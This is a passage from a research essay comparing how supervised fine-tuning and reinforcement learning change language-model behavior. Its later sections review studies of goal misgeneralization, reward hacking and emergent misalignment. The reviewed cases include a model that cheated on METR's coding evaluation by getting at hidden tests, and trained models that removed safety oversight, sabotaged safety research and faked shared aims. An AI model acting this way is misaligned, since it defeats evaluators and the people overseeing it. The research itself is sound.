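| Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |

REINFORCE, used here without a baseline, forgot about as little as GRPO on two of the tasks. Its result on Countdown is weak evidence by itself, because it learned little there and a model that learns little has less opportunity to forget. GRPO's result is stronger evidence, because GRPO learned far more than SFT on that task and lost no performance elsewhere.

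In a June 2026 version of their paper, Lai and colleagues offer a different explanation, similar to that of Lu and colleagues. GRPO skips prompts on which every attempt earns the same score, whereas SFT trains on every demonstration, including those for problems far too hard for the model to solve.

Another result in the same paper fits this explanation poorly. When Lai and colleagues removed the prompts that the model could not yet solve, forgetting under GRPO rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. It should have fallen if updates on hard prompts were causing the forgetting. But the filter also removed about half the data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hard prompts. The results for 1–0 REINFORCE also count against part of the explanation, because that method keeps updating the model on prompts it always gets right and still causes little forgetting.

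The groups do agree that RL's advantage doesn't come mainly from an explicit KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues didn't use one. Chen and colleagues removed it with little effect, except when training Llama models to follow instructions. Without it, Lai and colleagues got almost the same average score (59.5 percent, compared with 60.0 percent with it), but training became unstable and they had to restart some runs from earlier checkpoints.

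### How recent the samples must be

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B with SFT on its own correct answers, and it lost 34.6 points on other tasks after learning general-knowledge questions and 25.3 after learning Countdown. With RL, it lost 0.3 points after the first task and none after the second. If the distribution of answers determined how much a model forgets, this SFT should have caused very little forgetting, because a model's own correct answers are samples from the always-successful distribution closest to its original one.

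The likely reason is that the model didn't learn the distribution its training answers came from. It saw at most five answers to each prompt and went through them twice. The digit task has only ten possible labels, so the training labels can represent the whole distribution. Five solutions to a word problem are a tiny fraction of what the model might have written, and SFT can fit those particular strings at the expense of equally good ones. A lower learning rate reduced both the forgetting and the gain on the new task, which fits this explanation.

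Chen and colleagues had Qwen models generate new answers at the start of each epoch and ran SFT on the correct ones. The models were at least as accurate on the new task as models trained with ordinary SFT, with little or no more forgetting than under RL. This may have worked because each set of answers was replaced before the model could fit it too closely. Models trained with SFT on answers saved from an RL run also forgot only slightly more than models trained with RL, so the answers need not come from the model at its current step.

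In the earlier calculation, SFT on filtered successes and RL initially update the model in the same direction. These results qualify that calculation, because the two methods can still end up far apart if SFT keeps using the first batch.

Developers who lack the compute for repeated sampling may want to measure how foreign a demonstration is to the model before training on it. Zhang and colleagues propose a score that adds, at each token, the log-probability the model gives the token and the entropy of the model's prediction, which measures its uncertainty. The score averages zero over the model's own samples. If another writer is as uncertain as the model, the score averages minus the KL divergence between them over that writer's text, so it tends to be negative.

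By this measure, text that looks to a person like a model's own writing can still be unlike what the model would write. Zhang and colleagues found this when they gave a model the correct answer and asked it to rewrite the solution in its usual style. They report that SFT based on their score, with demonstrations rewritten by their procedure, generalizes better than SimPO and other methods that learn from fixed comparisons. None of those methods samples from the current model, so the comparison doesn't show whether such data can replace RL.

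### One route or many

A model that always gives the same correct answer can be perfectly accurate, so accuracy doesn't measure whether training has narrowed the range of its answers. Researchers often use pass@k instead, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems one time in ten. With 100 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both. If RL trains it to solve the first every time and the second never, its accuracy rises from 10 to 50 percent, but its pass@100 falls from nearly 100 to 50 percent.

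Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported a similar pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Models trained with RL did better than their base models when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given many. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce. Fu and Liu's results are consistent with this conclusion, since their SFT and RL models tied after ten attempts at the longer commands.

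There have been two main replies. Wen, Liu and colleagues objected in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) that a base model given many attempts can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. When they also required the reasoning to be correct, RL kept its advantage. *ProRL* (2025) trained a model with RL for much longer and on more varied tasks, and reported that it solved some problems the base model never solved, however many attempts it made. So RL can sometimes extend what a model can do, but short runs on narrow data may mainly raise the probability of answers the model could already produce.

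Pass@k tests interchangeability only indirectly, because it counts solved problems without distinguishing the methods used. A model could lose all but one of its methods for each problem without changing its score. A direct test would sort correct solutions by method and compare each method's share before and after training.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) measured variety more directly in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from a model of people's preferences, and found that it made outputs less varied than SFT did. But such a reward can score two correct answers differently. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares a blunt and a warm reply to somebody panicking about a presentation. Both recommend a little practice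 and some rest, but RLHF can train a model to prefer the warm one. The reward may therefore have selected against the variety that was lost, so the finding is weak evidence about RL that rewards only correctness.

### Features inside the trained models

The experiments so far compare what models write, but differently worded responses may still share an internal cause. Shenfeld and colleagues compared the internal activity of base and trained models as they processed random Wikipedia paragraphs. They scored how similarly each trained model and the base model related the paragraphs to one another, with 1 meaning in the same way. The RL model scored 0.94, and an equally accurate SFT model scored 0.56.

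Internal measurements can be misleading, however. Shenfeld and colleagues also retested a claim that RL changes only a small part of a network. In their experiments, the changes appeared limited because a low-precision number format rounded small ones away. With a more precise format, RL changed weights throughout the network and performance stayed the same.

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for the features that differ between models trained with SFT and RL. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on 47,000 mathematics problems, using either SFT on a larger model's correct solutions or RL with a reward for the final answer. On a test of elementary science, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 78.5 percent before this training, 51.8 percent after SFT and 89.5 percent after RL.

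The researchers compared the models using a sparse crosscoder, a separate network that learns to reconstruct the activity of two or more models from one shared list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each feature, they calculated what share of its contribution went to the trained model. A share near 0.5 means that the base and trained models both use the feature, and a share near 1 means that it belongs almost entirely to the trained model.

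After either method, most features had a share near 0.5. SFT also produced many features with shares above 0.8 and left some that only the base model used, while RL produced few of either kind. This fits the evidence that RL changes a model less than SFT does. But SFT used a learning rate 50 times as high as RL's and ran for one epoch. Ren and colleagues' SFT model had not fully recovered its ability to follow instructions after one epoch, so longer training might have given different results.

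Shi and colleagues also report that the features most specific to the SFT model appeared early and persisted, while those most specific to the RL model kept changing. This result is harder to interpret because each checkpoint had its own crosscoder, and they warn that features from separately trained crosscoders are not directly comparable. If RL changes every feature only slightly, small fluctuations could also change which ones rank as most specific.

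They then searched for features behind RL's success outside mathematics. For each of five tests, they took the questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right, and looked for features that were more active in the RL model. Fifty features met this condition on all five tests for the smaller model, and 16 did for the larger one.

When the researchers switched these features off in the RL models, the models could no longer solve 14 to 46 percent of the selected questions. When they set the features to a high value in the base models, those models solved 12.5 to 56 percent of questions they had previously failed. The interventions had similar effects on two tests that were not used to find the features.

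So the features do affect the answers, but the effects may be less specific than Shi and colleagues' choice of questions makes them look. The base model started at zero on these questions and the RL model at 100 percent, so any disturbance could only raise the base model's score and lower the RL model's. A base model that began to guess at random would get about a quarter of four-option questions right. Shi and colleagues report no comparison with randomly chosen features, which would show how much of the change came from disturbance alone.

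Features of this kind could be the shared elements that Palmer's account requires. But the features that Shi and colleagues found are common to different tests, and they might serve something that all multiple-choice questions require, such as settling on one option. Testing for an effect class still requires rewarding only correct factoring and checking whether the model also uses the quadratic formula more often. If switching off a shared feature then removed that increase without changing how often the model factors incorrectly, the two correct methods would have a common cause that faulty factoring lacks.

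## Cases where the rewarded result and the intended one come apart

RL strengthens whatever produces the part of a result that the reward function measures. In training, this part usually occurs together with the result the designers wanted, so a model can seem to have learned what they wanted. In a new situation, one may occur without the other, as when the teenager bolted a door that was still ajar. In some experiments of this kind, a model competently pursues the wrong result, which still fits the idea of an effect class. In others, training on flawed code changes how a model answers questions about politics or money, which is much harder to explain by the code's form or its result.

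### The agent that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with RL to play CoinRun, a simple video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

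The reward function correctly rewarded the agent for getting the coin. But in the training levels, an agent that touched the coin had also reached the end of the level and the wall. Suppose the designers had wanted the agent to reach the end and had given 10 points for that instead. Every run would have earned the same score, so the advantages and policy gradients would have been the same. With the same starting parameters and random choices, training would have produced the same agent. The rewards therefore contained no information about which of these results the designers had in mind, and Skinner's light switch has the same ambiguity.

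Something other than the reward had to determine which goal the agent learned. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn goals that depend on features their networks pick up easily, or goals that give guidance more often than the reward does. Moving right may be both kinds of goal. In further tests, the part of the network that chooses actions seemed to follow a direction, while the part that estimates future reward had learned to value a place. Whyte drew the same distinction between direction and place for rats that run east in a maze.

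Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its abilities outside its training conditions but uses them for something other than the intended goal. To distinguish this from simple incompetence, they compare two explanations of the agent's path τ, which is the sequence of situations it passes through and the actions it takes:

p_agent(τ) = sum over reward functions R of P(R) × P(τ | R)

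p_device(τ) = sum over policies d of P(d) × P(τ | d)

One definition of goal misgeneralization compares two probabilities of the path an agent takes. The first is the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some goal, averaged over the possible goals. The second is its probability if the agent is following some policy that nobody has optimized for a goal. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the test and the first probability is higher on average. The result depends on the prior probabilities of the goals, P(R), and of the unoptimized policies, P(d), which the researchers have to choose. They calculated the two probabilities only for a small grid world.

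The share of coins an agent collects is a poor guide to its goal, because a randomly placed coin is often in the agent's path. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way collected the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, and a baseline agent collected it in 55.50 percent. The trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards may explain the difference.

Varying the coin's position during training reduces the ambiguity, much as varied prompts helped in Sokoban. Misgeneralization fell sharply when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a paper by another group, agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level. But when Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese near the upper right corner of a maze, the agents kept using location as a guide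 unless the cheese could appear in quite a large area during training.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains how an agent can learn the wrong goal even when a few training levels penalize it. Suppose a coin worth 10 points is at the right end of 99 out of every 100 levels and somewhere else in the other one. An agent that always runs right still earns 99 percent of the available reward, so a training run that gets within 1 percent of the best score may produce that agent. The paper proposes judging an agent by its regret, which is the gap between its reward and the best available, in the mix of situations that makes this gap largest. The agent that always runs right then does very badly, because it loses all 10 points in the rare levels.

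When a reward is consistent with several goals, an agent's earlier training can affect which one it learns. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach colored shapes in mazes, some with one goal and others with two in succession, then let each agent choose between pairs of objects. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents learned less about the second goal's new features.

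The agents in this experiment generally followed shape more than color. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite. After training an agent to reach a yellow line, they offered it a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89 percent of the time. So the feature an agent follows also depends on the agent itself and on what it sees.

In each of these cases, the agent's behavior may be organized around a shared result, but the reward doesn't determine which one. The RL half of the hypothesis therefore has to allow for an effect class whose shared result nobody intended.

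### High scores without the intended work

The coin agent's reward function was correct, but its training levels were too similar. In reward hacking, the reward function itself is faulty, as when a program can pass its tests by interfering with them. The hypothesis predicts such exploits under RL because RL strengthens them like any other rewarded behavior.

Models can learn their first exploits before RL begins. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that exploits learned during SFT can lead to extreme reward hacking during RL, even in weak models, and that the behavior carries over to other kinds of task. In the earlier three-response example, SFT would make a rare but high-scoring response common enough for RL to sample and strengthen.

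Exploits can also make a model's abilities very hard to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR uses the results to estimate a 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes half the time.

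METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task doesn't allow. In some attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
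| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is far beyond the range in which its tasks give reliable results, and leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks. Other benchmark results led METR to conclude that the model was not far ahead of other leading models. (METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post, but METR says that this review did not change its conclusions.)

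GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. RL may have taught the model to pursue scores, but METR didn't compare it with a version from before RL, and the wording of the instructions may also affect how often a model cheats. The model reasoned a good deal about the evaluation environment, as one would expect if the score currently controlled its behavior, but a habit of looking for loopholes could produce much the same reasoning.

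### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Bad behavior learned on one kind of task can carry over to unrelated ones, an effect Betley and colleagues (2025) called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. Afterwards, the model sometimes gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as praising dictators or recommending crimes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model gave harmful answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent of the time on a broader set of 48.

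According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not arise after fine-tuning on secure code, and it largely disappeared when the training data contained the same insecure code but the user had asked for it for a security course. The security-course control is hard to fit into the division between form and effect, because the code is nearly identical in the two data sets and would do the same damage if run. The main difference is the request, and therefore what the answer suggests about the person or system giving it. The infants in the lamp experiment also learned different things from the same movement, depending on the adult's situation.

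A defender of form classes could reply that SFT teaches a relation between requests and answers, and that the two data sets demonstrate different relations. In one, the assistant gives users the flawed code they asked for, while in the other it gives them something harmful that they didn't ask for. Recommending a crime to someone who needs money would also fit the second relation. But a "form" this general doesn't depend on the wording of an answer or even on the kinds of steps in it, and is closer to a description of how somebody treats other people.

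Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect outside programming. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and gave each question a correct, a subtly wrong and an obviously wrong answer. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after SFT on either kind of wrong answer, but not on the correct ones. For example, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested bank robbery to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice.

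They also produced the effect with RL. A grader rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for inaccurate answers in some runs and accurate ones in others. Many of the models rewarded for inaccuracy became misaligned. In RL, the model wrote its own answers and got only a score for each, so it is less likely that the effect in SFT comes only from the model copying some hidden peculiarity of the demonstrations. Training also made the models less coherent, so the researchers chose checkpoints that kept incoherent answers below set limits.

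In the RL runs, models without safety training became more misaligned than those with it, but this difference did not appear after SFT. Wang and colleagues suspect that the starting model matters more when it generates its own training data. This fits the earlier evidence that RL tends to preserve a model's existing preferences.

The security-course control does not always work in smaller models. Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on each version of the code. A judge model rated 1.8 to 5.2 percent of answers as misaligned after the insecure version and 4.5 to 8.0 percent after the educational one. The first update pushed the model slightly further toward misaligned answers with the insecure version than with the educational one, but this did not lead to a matching difference in what the model wrote.

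### From learned exploits to other misconduct

Bad advice harms the user directly, but an exploit may only earn an undeserved score. *School of Reward Hacks* (2025) fine-tuned models on demonstrations of reward hacking in harmless tasks to test whether this also leads to broader misconduct. Some but not all of the models became misaligned in other ways.

Wang and colleagues ran two closely related experiments, each with a matched control. In the first, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 solutions that got around the tests of a coding task, and compared it with a copy fine-tuned on honest solutions. In the second, they used RL to train a model from the o3-mini family with a grader that did not detect interference with tests. By the end of training, the model exploited the tests about 80 percent of the time, while a copy trained with a stricter grader almost never did.

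All four models scored 0 percent on the main test of misalignment. But the two that had learned exploits were more likely to claim answers that required tools they didn't have, and to remove safety oversight when it conflicted with their objective. GPT-4o also made up more facts about events it couldn't know about, but the o3-mini model did not.

I would put these results closer to an effect class than Betley and colleagues' results. An invented answer or a defeated test can pass for success, and removing oversight can raise the number the model is told to maximize, while praising a dictator does neither.

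In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained models on coding tasks from the company's own RL training, after telling them about possible exploits in prompts or synthetic documents. According to Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models that learned the exploits went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share their developers' aims. The most reliable remedy was a training prompt that described exploiting the tests as acceptable. Models trained with it still learned the exploits but did not develop the broader misconduct.

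In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result with open models, because Anthropic's models and training tasks are private. They trained versions of Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS on programming problems whose tests had three known weaknesses. For some models, the prompt described the weaknesses and asked the model not to use them. Other models learned about the weaknesses from about 70,000 synthetic documents. For comparison, the researchers ran the same RL with the weaknesses removed.

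Exploitation was common, but broader misalignment was inconsistent. The next table shows results from some of the more misaligned runs, in percent. In the monitoring test, the model can prevent the use of a system that could detect misalignment. In the colleague test, it can invent an offense by a human colleague to gain influence.

| Model and source of information | Average of six tests | Betley and colleagues' questions | Monitoring test | Colleague test |
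|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, prompt | 4.0 | 2.1 | 1 | 18 |
| Olmo 32B, prompt | 6.4 | 1.2 | 7 | 27 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompt | 4.1 | 1.3 | 18 | 4 |
| Olmo 7B, documents | 12.8 | 2.5 | 4 | 65 |
| Olmo 32B, documents | 6.3 | 2.1 | 9 | 25 |

The colleague test alone contributes almost 11 of the 12.8 points in the highest average. On the questions originally used to define emergent misalignment, the rates are between 1 and 3 percent. The comparison is also imperfect, because training on the documents raised misalignment in two of the four models before RL began, and the Olmo 7B model without exploits also became slightly more misaligned. Researchers are probably less likely to publish an attempt that produces no misalignment, so the published results may overstate how often it occurs.

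Jose and Stastny found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They changed the tests for 103 coding problems so that correct solutions would fail. After RL, models that had learned to exploit the tests were more misaligned than models trained in an environment without weaknesses. When the training prompt described exploits as acceptable, the models still exploited the tests but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to. Golechha and colleagues had found no measurable benefit from such prompts, and we don't know why the two studies differ.

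In the prompt experiment, the extra sentences gave the model permission to use exploits that would otherwise have been ways of working around its task. Reward favored the same exploits for the same result with or without those sentences. If reward had only taught the model a class of score-raising actions, the permission should have made little difference to what the model did elsewhere.

### What earlier associations add

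Jose and Stastny then tried to separate exploits from misalignment before RL began. They trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model came to describe reward hacking favorably, even when an opponent argued with it. But after learning the exploits, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. On a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, the four runs with the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55, and the five runs without them scored 0.25 to 0.36.

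A different set of about 19,000 documents had the intended effect. They described models that hack rewards in the terms people might use for consequentialists, who judge actions by their outcomes. After the model learned to exploit the tests, it gave consequentialist reasons for its answers to moral questions much more often. Neither the documents alone nor RL alone had a comparable effect. The exploits and rewards were the same kind as before, so the documents must have helped determine what else changed when the model learned to exploit the tests.

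Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one. They think the model had already learned from its original training text to associate reward hacking with bad intentions. That would explain why favorable documents failed, but it doesn't fully explain why they made matters worse. The documents may have strengthened the link between exploits and misconduct by discussing the two together. The experiment used only one model and one RL environment.

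### A class held together by character

These results suggest a third kind of class, which I will call a character class. It is a set of responses that a model learns and carries over together because they suggest the same kind of speaker or the same intention.

Wang and colleagues describe how training a model to give bad advice could also make other malicious behavior more likely. A model's original training text includes the words of many kinds of people, some of them malicious, and predicting what they write next requires the model to represent how they differ. When developers later train the model to give bad advice, the training can raise the probability of that advice by making the model more like a malicious speaker, which also makes the speaker's other habits more likely. On this account, reward can strengthen a character as easily as demonstrations can, since either may favor a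 response that character would give.

The researchers looked for these characters inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a network similar to the crosscoder described earlier but fitted to one model. One feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable speakers. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made fine-tuned models less misaligned. The researchers had selected features partly for these effects, so the effects alone are weak evidence for the account. Stronger evidence is that the same feature distinguished aligned from misaligned models in every field of advice they examined.

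Nadaf looked for a character in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any fine-tuning. He had the model process the same text twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. The differences in the model's internal activity were similar in four unrelated fields. Removing that part of the activity throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing a random part of the same size changed nothing. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time.

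However, removing the activity also prevented the model from learning the bad advice. A model that hasn't learned the narrow behavior has nothing to carry over, so the drop to zero doesn't show that the character links the narrow behavior with the broad one. Adding the activity to an untrained model avoids this problem, but it shows only that the activity can cause misaligned answers, not that fine-tuning normally works through it.

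### Rival explanations

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* argues for the simplest rival explanation, that fine-tuning erodes earlier safety training. Training on long chains of thought also made a model comply with more harmful requests, which can be explained without a malicious character. But Wang and colleagues found emergent misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Fine-tuning on correct advice didn't produce it, even though this also changes a model's parameters. Erosion may add to the effect in some models, but it can't be the whole explanation.

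The broad change may instead be a by-product of optimization. Updates that help with the narrow task may also change parts of the network that other behavior uses, without involving any representation of a speaker. Nadaf tested this by spreading the same amount of bad data over four fields instead of one. If misalignment were a by-product of each narrow task, he argues, spreading the data should dilute it, but misalignment increased. That fits the idea that bad advice in several fields is stronger evidence of a bad adviser. His measurements of the first update fit that idea less well, because an update on ordinary harmless conversation pushed the model toward misaligned answers more than an update on insecure code did. Much of what the measure picks up therefore has nothing to do with character.

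Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on a question before narrow fine-tuning can predict how aligned its answer will be afterwards. They also tried several training schedules and found no strong case in which a model learned the narrow task equally well with less damage to its broader alignment. The link between learning the task and this damage therefore seems to depend on something already in the model, which may or may not be a character.

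If a character explains emergent misalignment, there is probably more than one. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 13 data sets known to cause emergent misalignment. They tested each model for eight kinds of misconduct, such as deception, discrimination and flattery, and left out questions from the field it had trained on. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misconduct often misbehaved in different ways. Wang and colleagues found that training on insecure code led to more talk of control and invasions of privacy, while training on bad advice led to more harmful advice. Training on obviously wrong advice also activated features for sarcasm, so some models may be imitating someone sarcastic rather than someone malicious.

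Some reported misalignment may not be misconduct. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers written by people, misaligned and incoherent answers appeared together, and models trained on harmless data sets did almost as badly as those trained on malicious ones. Domingues and colleagues add that the measured rate depends on the questions, the judge model and the threshold for calling an answer misaligned. In their own tests, models trained on harmless answers to the same prompts showed almost no increase in misconduct, which is good evidence that the effect is real. But they trained each model only once on each data set, so some of the differences between individual profiles may be chance.

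Skinner and Palmer test whether a class of behavior is real by checking whether its members become more or less frequent together. Wang and colleagues ran something close to an extinction test on a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. They fine-tuned it again on correct health advice, and after 35 updates its misaligned answers had almost disappeared, although the new training data contained no code and no questions about dictators. The misaligned answers evidently formed one class. Writing insecure code was partly separate, because the retrained model still did it more often than a model fine-tuned on secure code.

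Palmer's account could explain this without a third kind of class. If training strengthens small internal elements, and one of them represents a malicious speaker, then flawed code and praise for a dictator share that element even though they have no words or results in common. Responses could then share a character as well as a form or an effect. An experimenter couldn't have found this shared character by comparing the two responses or their consequences, because it depends on which speakers the model learned to tell apart before fine-tuning.
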